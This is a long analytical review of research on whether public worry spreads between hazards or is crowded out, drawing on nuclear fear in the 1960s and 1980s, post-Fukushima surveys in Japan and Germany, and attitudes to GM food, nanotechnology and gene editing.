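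The Vietnam War, which many activists blamed for the general decline, came too late to have started it. Major American escalation began in February 1965, but Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had described the public's changed mood in January 1964. The Student Peace Union had also collapsed by then or soon after. The war probably made the decline deeper and longer, and it certainly lowered the number of people who named nuclear war in polls that allowed only a few answers. It also plainly crowded out disarmament within protest organisations. At SANE's board meeting in July 1966, nuclear tests and disarmament were item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

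Two more of Boyer's explanations have the same problem with dates. Nuclear power did not gain momentum until the mid-1960s. Deterrence theory, which holds that each side's ability to destroy the other prevents war, reassured many people, but the US government began to promote it widely only towards 1967. Boyer also considers the influence of the arms industry and "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for the deadening of feelings about an unbearable threat. He objects that both were present throughout the period and so cannot explain why concern rose and fell.

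Better relations between the superpowers do fit the timing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had ended peacefully, and Americans welcomed the treaty as a first step towards ending the nuclear danger. Boyer accepts that this relief had some rational basis, because the danger depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have. The two explanations are hard to separate because the treaty both removed most fallout and signalled friendlier relations.

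Fear of nuclear war returned around 1980, when relations with the Soviet Union worsened, although American and Soviet tests were still underground. Widespread fear of war therefore did not depend on fallout. The end of fallout may have sped up the decline in fear after 1963, particularly among parents who first became concerned because of fallout in their children's milk, but the state of superpower relations accounts for both the decline and the return.

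### Memories of bombed cities

People may also have been able to fear nuclear war because they had seen something like it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain why campaigners could mobilise the public against nuclear weapons, while warnings about human extinction from AI have not, in their view, had that effect. Nuclear bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. They write that the devastation of that war was "still very much a part of lived human experience in 1983".

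Early surveys offer some support for this. Eberhart (2020), a reissue of an article on American surveys from 1946, reported that virtually every adult could think about the bomb itself, although most people's thinking stopped far short of the policy questions it raised. Memory may have made nuclear war easier to imagine, but later changes in concern are harder to explain this way. The share of Americans naming war as the most urgent problem fell by three-quarters between 1959 and 1965, when most adults could still remember the Second World War. Fear was high again in 1981, when fewer could.

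Most Americans had also never been in a bombed city. They knew such places from photographs and newsreels, which people with no memory of the war can see too. In *Sensitizing People by Making the Abstract Concrete*, Granberg and Faye (1972) studied the effect of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki on University of Missouri students, whom they tested immediately after the viewing. The film increased the students' anxiety about nuclear war, made them less keen to survive one, and lowered the number of casualties they considered tolerable. Boyer wonders whether the effect soon wore off, as it does for drivers who slow down after passing a terrible accident and speed up again a few miles later.

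More recent experiments mostly measure support for using nuclear weapons, which can change without any change in fear. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, a summary by an anti-war group, describes two survey experiments in which vivid information about the consequences made Americans less willing to support a nuclear strike. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 experiment that paired arguments for and against using the bomb. Support fell significantly when researchers warned that an American strike would make later strikes by other countries more likely, which is a chain of future events rather than something people could remember.

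A stronger test of the memory argument would compare people of the same age from cities that were heavily bombed and cities that were not. Such work would need a more organised research field than now exists. Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles on people's responses to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, many of them scattered, one-off studies.

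### The return of fear and *The Day After*

By the early 1980s the United States was increasing military spending, and President Ronald Reagan was warning that the Soviet Union was better able to wage nuclear war. In *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Official reassurances did not help. Thomas Jones, a defence official, suggested that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth, if there were "enough shovels to go around". By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one.

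On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had thought of making a film about nuclear war after he saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties and hoped the broadcast would win over millions of viewers, while conservatives feared that it would cause panic.

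Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) interviewed members of the public two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. In *Fallout From The Day After*, they report substantial effects on how salient nuclear war was to people, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was. People became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and less eager to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent one, yet more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially those who had seen the film.

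Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak plausibly attribute this to the enormous publicity around the broadcast, but if they are right, the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, and anyone interviewed after that could have been reacting to the news. Answering the same questions a second time may also have changed some of the answers.

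Two other studies found much less. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Views on nuclear war and defence changed little. The researchers also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass movement. A dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effects of exposure to the film, but it found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore have been misleading.

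The results conflict less than they seem to. Crossen and colleagues took their first measurement after weeks of publicity, so they could detect only the film's additional effect that evening. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier, so they could also capture part of the publicity's effect. They also asked about salience, feelings and intentions, whereas the polls that found little change mostly asked about government policy. A viewer could be horrified by the film without changing their opinion of the freeze. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour, and telephone lines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

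Crossen and colleagues did find one surprising change, a rise in support for Reagan. An interview shown after the film may explain this more simply than a backlash against the freeze campaigners would. Immediately after the film, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that American policy existed to prevent it. Viewers could accept the film's warning entirely and still conclude that the country needed a strong deterrent. Some viewers dismissed the film as propaganda, but they already favoured deterrence, so this was disagreement rather than backlash.

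## The Fukushima accident in Japan and in Europe

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan set off a tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Waves of up to 15 metres swept over the 5.7-metre sea walls and destroyed the diesel generators that ran the emergency cooling. Three reactors melted down and released radioactive material over a wide area. The earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing and drove about 330,000 from their homes.

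Large surveys from before and after the Fukushima accident asked about many worries at once, whereas researchers studying the fallout scare of the 1950s have to rely on scattered polls. After the accident, worry about most other hazards stayed the same or fell in Japan, but worry about the environment and climate change rose in Germany, more than 5,000 miles away.

### Anxiety in Japan

*The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* (Nakayachi and Nagaya, 2016) compared national surveys from January 2008, January 2012 and February 2015. Surveyors drew names at random from local residents' registers, left questionnaires at people's homes and collected them later. The surveys had 1,192, 1,138 and 1,073 respondents, a little over half of the people sampled each time. Respondents rated their anxiety about 51 hazards from 0 (none) to 5 (great). The table shows nine of them.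 Changes smaller than about 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

| Hazard | Average in 2008 | Change by 2012 | Change from 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant accident | 3.34 | +0.76 | −0.47 |
| Earthquake | 3.99 | +0.25 | −0.23 |
| Cancer | 3.81 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| War | 3.47 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Nanotechnology | 2.45 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | 3.20 | −0.29 | +0.70 |
| Genetically modified organisms | 3.09 | −0.37 | +0.01 |
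| Global warming | 3.98 | −0.41 | −0.08 |
| Agrochemicals | 3.43 | −0.51 | −0.08 |

By 2012 anxiety had risen for only three of the 51 hazards: nuclear accidents, earthquakes and a crisis in the national pension system. It had fallen for 27, many of them involving food, chemicals, medicine or the environment, and had not detectably changed for the other 21.

These ratings show no sign that worry spread from reactors to other technologies. A general bad mood, like the one Johnson and Tversky created with their stories, should have raised all the ratings, although a mood from March 2011 would probably have passed by the following January. Worry doesn't seem to have spread by similarity either, since the rating for agrochemicals, which include the pesticides that Rachel Carson compared to fallout, fell the most.

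The results also count against the idea that worry spreads through distrust of institutions. Nakayachi had earlier found that public trust in the organisations managing earthquake and nuclear risks dropped markedly after the disaster. Yet people became less anxious about the side effects of medicines, medical malpractice and food additives. Their anxiety about these should have risen if they had extended their distrust to everyone in charge of a dangerous technology.

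The accident did not make people more afraid of war either. Anxiety about war changed by −0.05 and anxiety about a missile strike by −0.01. Neither question mentioned nuclear weapons, but the worst reactor accident in 25 years should have affected the answers somewhat if feelings about reactors and bombs were as closely connected as some historians have supposed.

The transfer ratio from nuclear accidents to global warming is −0.41 divided by 0.76, or about −0.54. For nanotechnology it is −0.17 divided by 0.76, or about −0.22. These figures measure crowding out only if the disaster caused both changes, which the surveys can't establish.

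### Was worry displaced?

Nakayachi and two other colleagues had already attributed the falls in anxiety between 2008 and 2012 to the finite pool of worry. By the 2015 survey, anxiety about earthquakes had returned to its 2008 level, and anxiety about nuclear accidents had lost well over half of its increase. If those two fears had displaced the others, the others should have been able to recover as they eased. But of the 27 hazards about which anxiety had fallen, it rose again for only terrorism and airplane accidents. It fell further for mad cow disease and the depletion of oil, and did not detectably change for the remaining 23.

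Nakayachi and Nagaya had predicted that the old worries would not return. They thought that a catastrophe pushes other worries aside suddenly, whereas calm returns slowly, without any event dramatic enough to bring those worries back. This is possible, since people can have a limited capacity for worry without always reaching the limit. But it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it would then be compatible with the old worries returning or not returning.

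Anxiety about terrorism rose by 0.70 points because Islamic State killed two Japanese hostages shortly before the 2015 survey, and television repeatedly showed the group's videos of them. Anxiety about nuclear accidents and earthquakes fell by a combined 0.70 points, so someone who believes people have a fixed pool of worry could argue that worry about terrorism replaced worry about the other two.

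In the earlier period, from 2008 to 2012, the falls far exceeded the rises. Anxiety about nuclear accidents and earthquakes rose by a combined 1.0 points, while anxiety about 27 other items fell by a combined 7.5. If the total amount of worry were fixed, the remaining 6.5 points must have gone to something not on the list. This is possible, because the questionnaire had no separate items for tsunamis or for radiation in food, but 6.5 points is a lot for such omissions to explain.

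A simpler explanation is that some of the ratings were unusually high in 2008. During 2007, several Japanese food companies admitted to mislabelling their products, and the public voted for the character meaning "deception" to represent the year. At the end of January 2008, news broke that Chinese frozen dumplings contaminated with pesticide had poisoned several people in Japan, possibly in time to affect the last questionnaires. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Al Gore had just shared the Nobel Peace Prize, and the price of oil reached 100 dollars a barrel for the first time that January.

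The largest falls match these stories well. They include falls in worry about agrochemicals (−0.51), chemical food additives (−0.43), global warming (−0.41), mislabelled food (−0.34) and the depletion of oil (−0.31). Worry about cancer, heart disease, traffic accidents and suicide, which kill many people every year regardless of the news, did not change. Fading news coverage would produce this pattern, but a limited capacity for worry would not obviously reduce worry about agrochemicals while leaving worry about cancer unchanged. The match is only suggestive, because the surveys did not measure news coverage. A survey in 2010 would have shown whether the worries that fell had already subsided before the earthquake.

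Respondents may also have used the scale differently after the disaster. Someone who has watched a tsunami sweep away a town might rate food additives 2 instead of 3 without being any less worried about them. This too should have lowered the ratings for cancer and traffic accidents, so it probably explains little. Different people answered each survey, and the share aged 60 or over rose from 32% in 2008 to 41% in 2012. The comparison did not adjust for age.

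### Concern in Germany

The German evidence is stronger because it comes from interviewing the same people twice over a short time. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running annual survey of about 20,000 people, and concentrates on 10,089 people who answered in both 2010 and 2011. The 2011 interviews took several months, so about half of these people happened to answer before 11 March and half on that day or later.

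The researchers calculated each person's change in concern since 2010 and compared the average change in the two halves. This removes the influence of lasting traits and of anything that raised everyone's concern between the two years. They also adjusted for the time of year. Any remaining difference should be the effect of the accident, provided no other event in March 2011 had a similar effect.

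People in the panel report whether they are very, somewhat or not at all concerned about various subjects. The table shows the accident's effect, in percentage points, on the share who were very concerned.

| Subject | Change in share "very concerned" | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | +7.1 | ±1.7 |
| Climate change | +5.8 | ±1.4 |
| The economy | +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Health | +0.8 | ±1.8 |
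| Crime | −0.8 | ±2.6 |
| Job security | −0.9 | ±2.8 |

The estimated rise in the share of Germans who were very concerned about the environment ranges from 6 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. Goebel and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 20%, since the share had been a little under 30% before. The share who were at least somewhat concerned rose by only 2 points, from 89%, so the accident mainly intensified concern that people already had. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis for 11 March 2010 and 11 March 2012, when nothing relevant had happened.

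The rise in environmental concern may not be spillover. Many people would consider reactor safety part of environmental protection, so someone who became afraid only of reactors could have reported more concern about environmental protection. The panel did not ask about nuclear accidents separately, which also makes it impossible to calculate a transfer ratio.

Climate change is a clearer case of spillover, because a meltdown does not warm the planet. Goebel and colleagues offer three possible reasons why concern about climate change rose. The disaster may have made people more aware of environmental problems in general. Some may have reasoned that if Germany closed its reactors, it would burn more coal and gas, at least for a while. Others may have wrongly believed that nuclear power contributes to climate change. Only the first reason resembles the spread of a feeling, and the second is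 a sensible conclusion about energy policy.

The other four worries show no general rise and no crowding out. Given the margins of error, worry about jobs or crime could have fallen by 3 or 4 points, but not by as much as environmental concern rose. These results fit a spillover effect that weakens as hazards become less similar.

Germans have not always reacted to shocking events in this way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, average worry about the environment in the same panel fell by about 0.18 from 1.09, on a scale where 0 means no concern and 2 means great concern. That looks like crowding out, although the fall is statistically significant only if the analysis covers two years after the attacks rather than one. The domain of the event may matter, since a nuclear accident gives people a reason to think about the environment, while a terrorist attack gives them a reason to think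 about security. Consistent with this, Rohrer, Brümmer and colleagues (2021), in *Worries across time and age in the German Socio-Economic Panel study*, found that worry about peace peaked in 2003, the year of the Iraq War. But a shock from another domain doesn't always crowd out environmental worry, since *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) found no such effect in this panel in March 2020.

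### Nearby reactors

Three days after the accident, 70% of Germans told pollsters that a similar accident could happen in Germany. Goebel and colleagues argue that this fear explains most of the rise in concern, and that sympathy with Japan and alarm about reactors elsewhere explain less. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission later judged the same sequence of events virtually impossible in Germany, where the risk of a tsunami is marginal.

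To test their explanation that people feared their local reactor, the researchers calculated how far each person lived from the nearest nuclear plant. Among people 50 to 80 kilometres away, the share who were very concerned about the environment rose by 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 among everyone else. But among people living within 50 kilometres, the rise was no larger than elsewhere. Those who live closest may have moved there, or stayed there, because reactors don't worry them. That is plausible, but the researchers had no reason to expect it in advance, and without it the results only partly support their explanation.

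The accident also seems to have raised the share of Germans who described themselves as very unwilling to take risks, by nearly 2 percentage points from about 11%. This change evidently did not make people more worried about crime or their health, although it could in principle have made them more worried about everything.

Green Party supporters, whose party had campaigned against nuclear power since the early 1980s, did not become more concerned on average. More than half of them had already said they were very concerned about the environment before the accident, so they could not give a stronger answer afterwards.

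Goebel and colleagues looked for similar effects in Switzerland and the UK. The share of Swiss panel respondents who said protecting the environment mattered more to them than economic growth rose by 1.8 points between the winters of 2009–10 and 2011–12. They answered this question only in those two winters, so the change could be due to anything that happened in between. Swiss people who lived near a reactor did not change their answers more than others did. The British panel had no question about the environment. Its data show only that Fukushima did not measurably affect how satisfied or happy British people were, and Germans and the Swiss were no less satisfied with their lives either.

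### The German phase-out

Germany's government had extended the working lives of its reactors in 2010. On 14 March 2011 it reversed course and temporarily closed the oldest ones. On 30 May it announced that eight reactors would never reopen and that the rest would close by 2022. Parliament passed the plan into law a month later with 513 of 600 votes.

After the May announcement, the share of Germans who were very concerned about the environment fell by 8 to 10 points, which cancelled the whole increase. In 2012 it was no higher than before the accident. Goebel and colleagues conclude that the government's decision helped calm the public. The obvious alternative explanation is that the media turned to other subjects. Concern had begun to decline about six weeks after the accident, well before the announcement.

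The best evidence that the decision reduced concern comes from people whose nearest plant was among the eight that closed for good. Their concern had risen no more than other people's in March, but fell about 7 points more after the announcement. Fading news coverage is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because it should have affected everyone about equally. Concern also fell especially far among women and Green Party supporters.

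Goebel and colleagues also compared Fukushima with the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, after which West Germany did not abandon nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the share of Germans who were very concerned about the environment rose by 10 to 12 points from 40%. It had not fallen 81 days later, which is how long after Fukushima the government announced the phase-out in 2011. From 1987 to 1989 it was still 4 to 11 points higher than before the accident. Coverage of the two accidents in one leading newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, faded at almost the same pace. If fading coverage were enough to calm people, concern should have fallen in 1986 too.

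But the two accidents also differed in ways unrelated to policy. Chernobyl's fallout reached Germany and contaminated milk, vegetables and playgrounds. In November 1986, a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine, which could by itself have kept environmental concern high. The panel also conducts most of its interviews early in the year, so only about a fifth of the 1986 interviews took place after Chernobyl.

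The comparison with Switzerland is weaker still, because the Swiss government also decided in May 2011 to give up nuclear power, by not replacing its reactors when they wore out. Goebel and colleagues say that Switzerland took no comparable action, and point out that Swiss concern remained high at the end of 2011. But if a promise to phase out nuclear power reassures people, it should have reassured the Swiss too. Perhaps people need to see reactors close, as eight did in Germany.

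Goebel and colleagues also repeated their analysis with false dates for the decision, expecting to find no fall in concern. With 15 June as the date, they found a fall of only 1 point. If concern dropped on 30 May and stayed low, that test should have detected much of the drop, because most people interviewed after 15 June would have been less concerned than those interviewed in April. With 30 June, when parliament passed the law, the fall was nearly 10 points. The estimate is evidently sensitive to the choice of date. In a simpler comparison of people interviewed within 45 days of the announcement, the fall was about 5 points. The decision probably reduced concern, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

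Concern about climate change fell by 5.5 points after the government announced the phase-out, almost as much as it had risen. This is odd if people judged the decision by its effect on the climate, because closing reactors removes a low-carbon source of electricity. But the government presented the phase-out as part of a larger plan to replace nuclear power with renewable energy, which may have convinced people that it was dealing with climate change. The result also resembles Weber's single action bias, except that here the government acted on people's behalf. It suggests that when worry spreads from one hazard to another, acting against the first may reduce both worries, even if it doesn't make the second any less dangerous.

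### Why the results differ

The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. "Environmental protection" is broad enough to include reactors, whereas the Japanese survey listed nuclear accidents separately from chemical pollution, pesticides and 48 other hazards. Japanese respondents who had become afraid of radiation could rate nuclear accidents higher without changing their other ratings. But wording cannot explain the results for climate change, which both surveys asked about by name. Concern about it rose in Germany and fell in Japan.

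The timing of the surveys probably matters more. The German increase appeared within weeks of the disaster and was gone by 2012. Japan was not surveyed until January 2012, too late to detect a similar increase that lasted until the summer of 2011. In 2012 the two countries differed less, with concern back at its earlier level in Germany and below it in Japan. If news in 2007 inflated the Japanese ratings for 2008, even this smaller difference may have little to do with Fukushima.

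Direct exposure could explain some of the remaining difference. Most Germans saw the disaster only on television and could think about what it meant for energy policy. Many Japanese had relatives to find, homes to rebuild or food to check for radiation, and may have been too preoccupied to worry as much about nanotechnology. Goebel and colleagues mention a study by Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe in which people in the harder-hit regions of Japan became more willing to take risks, the opposite of the change in Germany. Living through a catastrophe may make lesser dangers seem more tolerable. If so, anxiety about other hazards should have fallen most near the damaged coast and least in the far south-west. Nakayachi and Nagaya report only national averages, so their results cannot show whether it did.

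Government action may have affected later worry in Japan too. Nakayachi and Nagaya attribute the decline in nuclear anxiety between 2012 and 2015 to several years passing without another accident. But when they conducted the 2015 survey, no Japanese reactor was generating electricity, because operators had shut them down for inspection and had to satisfy new safety rules before restarting them. People may have worried less partly because the reactors were off. Anxiety about nuclear accidents was still 0.3 points higher in 2015 than in 2008. In Germany, where no accident had happened, environmental concern had returned to its old level within a year.

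## Genetically modified food and the technologies that followed it

The surveys around the Fukushima accident tracked worries that people already had. In the early 2000s, scientists and campaigners in Britain asked whether worry could spread from genetic modification (GM), which was well known, to nanotechnology, which most people had never heard of. GM typically inserts foreign DNA into a plant or animal. Nanotechnology manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules to make products such as stain-resistant clothes and food containers that kill bacteria.

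### "The next GM"

GM food met fierce opposition in Europe. The European Union suspended approvals of new GM organisms in 1998, and Switzerland has kept them out of its agriculture since 2005, as Bearth, Kaptan and Kessler (2022) recount in *Genome-edited versus genetically-modified tomatoes*. In *Nanotechnology and the public interest*, Miller (2008) described a widespread belief that the public had "effectively stalled a new industry".

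Derek Burke, who had chaired the British government's advisory committee on novel foods, expected the same fight over nanotechnology. In early 2003 he heard a Friends of the Earth campaigner argue on the radio that it would damage the environment, upset consumers and give multinational companies more power. Burke (2003), in *'This will be like no other debate'*, wrote that the campaign closely resembled the start of the one against GM crops. He advised scientists to form a rebuttal group and answer every story within 48 hours. The think tank Demos drew a different lesson. According to Pincock, in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*, its 2004 report urged companies to open a public debate early, including on who would own the technology and who would benefit. (The "backlash" in Pincock's title is opposition to a technology, not to a warning about one.)

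Some campaigners deliberately linked GM food and nanotechnology. In November 2004 the anti-GM site GMWatch (2004) publicised a sixty-page report on nanotechnology in farming by the campaigning organisation ETC Group. Campaigners also put questions to Burke's old committee, calling for nanotech foods to be withdrawn, assessed and labelled. This issue linkage is little evidence of what ordinary shoppers thought. C-Lab's *Is nanotechnology "the next GM"?* (2005) remarked that much of the public had never heard of nanotechnology.

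People who expected nanotechnology to repeat the GM food controversy thought the two technologies seemed alike, since both alter things on a scale too small to see and both can end up in food. The companies and regulators in charge also seemed alike. Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues examined this second similarity in *From Bio to Nano* by interviewing people who had shaped Britain's GM rules before 1999. Regulators had assessed GM crops one at a time for direct risks to health or the environment, using methods that grew partly out of the disputes over nuclear power. But these assessments could not answer many people's objections that GM food was unnatural, that governments and companies had already made the important decisions, or that corporations would control the food supply.

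If such objections drove the opposition, it could spread to any technology that the same institutions handled in the same way. But Kearnes and colleagues doubted the value of comparing GM and nanotechnology directly, because the two technologies come from different disciplines and differ greatly in scope.

### Surveys that found a link

The most direct study of spillover is *Are attitudes toward labeling nano products linked to attitudes toward GMO?* (2019), in which Akin, Yeo and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of nearly 3,000 American adults. They told respondents that some scientists oppose labels on nanotechnology products because labels would confuse customers and raise prices, while others support them because consumers have a right to know. Respondents then said how strongly they agreed that such products should be labeled.

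People who saw more risk in GM organisms were more supportive of labels on nanotechnology products. Other opinions changed this pattern. According to the university's summary, *Public opinion on GMOs might impact similar technologies in stores* (2018), people who saw benefits in GM were less likely to want the labels, even if they saw few benefits in nanotechnology. People with less trust in scientific authorities were more likely to want them if they also thought GM had no benefits for society. Akin and colleagues suggest that people who know little about nanotechnology fall back on their opinion of GM, but call the evidence preliminary.

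GM was much better known than nanotechnology, so opinions of nanotechnology are unlikely to have shaped opinions of GM. But a common cause could have shaped both. Someone who distrusts food companies may see risks in GM and want labels on nano products without comparing the two. The effect of perceived GM benefits is a little harder to explain this way, because a trait that only made people more or less cautious would not change how much they relied on their view of nanotechnology's benefits. A common cause could still explain the effect if, for example, people who like GM also know more about technology in general.

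Because Akin and colleagues measured support for labels rather than worry about nanotechnology, their survey can't provide a transfer ratio. *Past Debates, Fresh Impact on Nano-Enabled Food* (Ho, Goh and colleagues, 2020) came closer to comparing similar attitudes to two technologies. It surveyed 1,000 people in Singapore about GM food and about food with tiny additives that improve its flavour, nutrition or shelf life. It measured attitudes to GM food by asking, for instance, whether the food seemed delightful, nutritious, fresh and appealing. The university's summary, *Unfavourable attitudes toward genetically modified food predict negative feelings about other food technologies* (2020), reports that 305 respondents viewed GM food unfavourably and tended to dislike nano-enabled food too. It adds that seeing others eat nano-enabled food might not persuade them to try it.

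Shirley Ho and colleagues mainly analyzed how people's attention to the media relates to their attitudes, their sense of what others approve of, and ultimately their intention to eat nano-enabled food. They found that these relationships differed between people who liked GM food and people who disliked it, and interpreted the difference as spillover. But Ho acknowledged that the cause might be a general rejection of food made with technology, which would be a common cause rather than spillover.

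Asking about more foods would have helped to separate spillover from a general suspicion of unfamiliar or processed food. General suspicion would be a less likely explanation if attitudes to GM predicted attitudes to nano-enabled food much better than they predicted attitudes to canned or imported food. A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, would help more, especially while worry about GM was changing, as it was in Japan between 2008 and 2012.

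### Signs that people judge the two separately

Jennifer Kuzma and three colleagues surveyed 1,117 American consumers and found that people seemed to approach genetically modified (GM) food and food made with nanotechnology differently. NC State's *Public Response to New Technologies in Food Depends on the Type of Tech* reports that people who wanted labels on nano-food were less willing to buy it, but this was not true of GM food. Women were more likely than men to want GM labels, and religious people were more willing to buy GM food, but neither gender nor religion seemed to affect views of nano-food. People who trusted the government to manage GM food responsibly were more likely to want restrictions on it, but no such link appeared for nano-food.

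If people simply extended their opinion of GM to nano-food, the groups that disagreed about one should also disagree about the other, though perhaps less. The survey may have been too small to show this. If women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to want GM labels, and half of that difference carried over, the gap for nano-food would be 5 points, which is smaller than the gap of about 6 points that chance alone can produce in a survey of this size. An earlier survey of Americans found that women viewed nanotechnology less favourably than men did, although it asked about nanotechnology in general rather than food.

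That earlier survey was part of an experiment by the law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues in December 2006. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports the full results, and *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) gives a shorter account. About 1,500 participants read only a brief, neutral description of nanotechnology. Of those who already knew something about it, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) notes that many observers had concluded from similar polls that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more.

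But the participants who knew about nanotechnology also worried less about GM food, nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have made them less worried about guns. Braman and colleagues concluded that something else, such as an individualistic outlook, made people both curious about nanotechnology and less worried about many risks. The same outlook could make attitudes to GM food and nanotechnology correlate.

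Another 350 or so participants also read a paragraph on the benefits of nanotechnology and one on its risks. The benefits included stronger materials, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The risks included harm from breathing in the particles, damage to the environment and invisible monitoring devices. The table shows how favourably people then rated nanotechnology, from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). "Hierarchical" people are more comfortable with differences in authority and status than "egalitarian" people, and "individualists" value personal and commercial freedom more than "communitarians" do.

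| Cultural outlook | Brief description only | With benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information barely changed the average, but it divided people. Hierarchical individualists went from slightly less favourable than egalitarian communitarians to clearly more favourable. Braman and colleagues argue that people accept or dismiss claims about risk depending on whether those claims suit their values. Individualists resist warnings that could justify restrictions on business, while egalitarians more readily believe that industry is dangerous because they already blame it for inequality.

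These shifts are small, and they are imprecise because each outlook had fewer than 100 informed participants on average. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant.

The experiment suggests how worries about GM and nanotechnology could become correlated without either affecting the other. As people learn about nanotechnology, their values may lead them to take the same side they already take on GM. But the results don't rule out spillover. In ISHN's *Study examines perceptions of nanotechnology safety*, Kahan says that people's reactions to nanotechnology matched their views of other risks, such as climate change. Some participants may have formed their opinion by comparing nanotechnology with a technology they already disliked. To test this, the researchers would have had to change people's opinion of GM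 or another technology first, but they changed only the information about nanotechnology.

### The revolt that did not come

Nanotechnology seems never to have faced public opposition on the scale of the GM dispute. Food Manufacture's *‘Techno disasters’ Matter, think tank warns nanotech supporters* (2011) reported that at least 350 nano-based products were available in Europe. The think tank, Matter, had reviewed 23 publications on new technologies and found the public "excited but sceptical". By 2018 more than 1,800 nano products were on the American market, and the United States did not require labels on them.

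The headline of The Hindu's *Nanotechnology* (2011) went further, claiming that nobody had called for a halt because of the risks. That is wrong. Kearnes and colleagues quote a 2003 demand by the ETC Group for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. But the demand evidently did not win the kind of public support that had stopped GM approvals.

This is only weak evidence that GM worries don't spread, because people can't extend their worry to a product they don't know exists. In the 2006 survey, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and most were still unaware of it in 2018. John Gastil, one of Kahan's colleagues, predicted in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that nanotechnology might divide people as nuclear power and climate change had, but only once it became more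 prominent. Without labels or a widely reported accident, nanotechnology may never have become prominent enough to test his prediction.

Early efforts to avoid a dispute may also have worked. The Hindu attributes the Royal Society's detailed public report on nanotechnology in 2004 to fear that the technology would share GM's fate. Macnaghten's *Researching Technoscientific Concerns In-the-Making* describes how the same fear led funders and governments to involve social scientists in nanotechnology research from an early stage. The link with GM is clearer here than in any of the surveys, because the people involved gave GM as their reason. But they feared the public's reaction rather than the technology, so their caution is not evidence that worry about GM food itself had spread.

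### Gene-edited food

Gene editing is a better test than nanotechnology because it is much more similar to GM. It alters an organism's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding DNA from another species. *Consumer Preferences for Gene-Edited Foods* (Han, Asioli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published between 2013 and 2024, about a third of which compared gene editing with GM.

Consumers generally preferred gene-edited food to GM food and would often pay more for it. Americans and the French, for example, would pay more for gene-edited apples than for GM ones. However, one study found that Americans would pay more for gene-edited soybean oil than for GM soybean oil, but found no significant difference for apples. People who preferred editing tended to see it as more precise and less invasive.

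Even if people prefer gene-edited food to GM food, their opinions of GM may still affect their opinions of editing. Suppose a shopper would pay $1.00 for an ordinary apple, 80 cents for a gene-edited one and 60 cents for a GM one. Half of the shopper's dislike of GM may have carried over to editing, or the shopper may have judged editing independently and found it half as objectionable.

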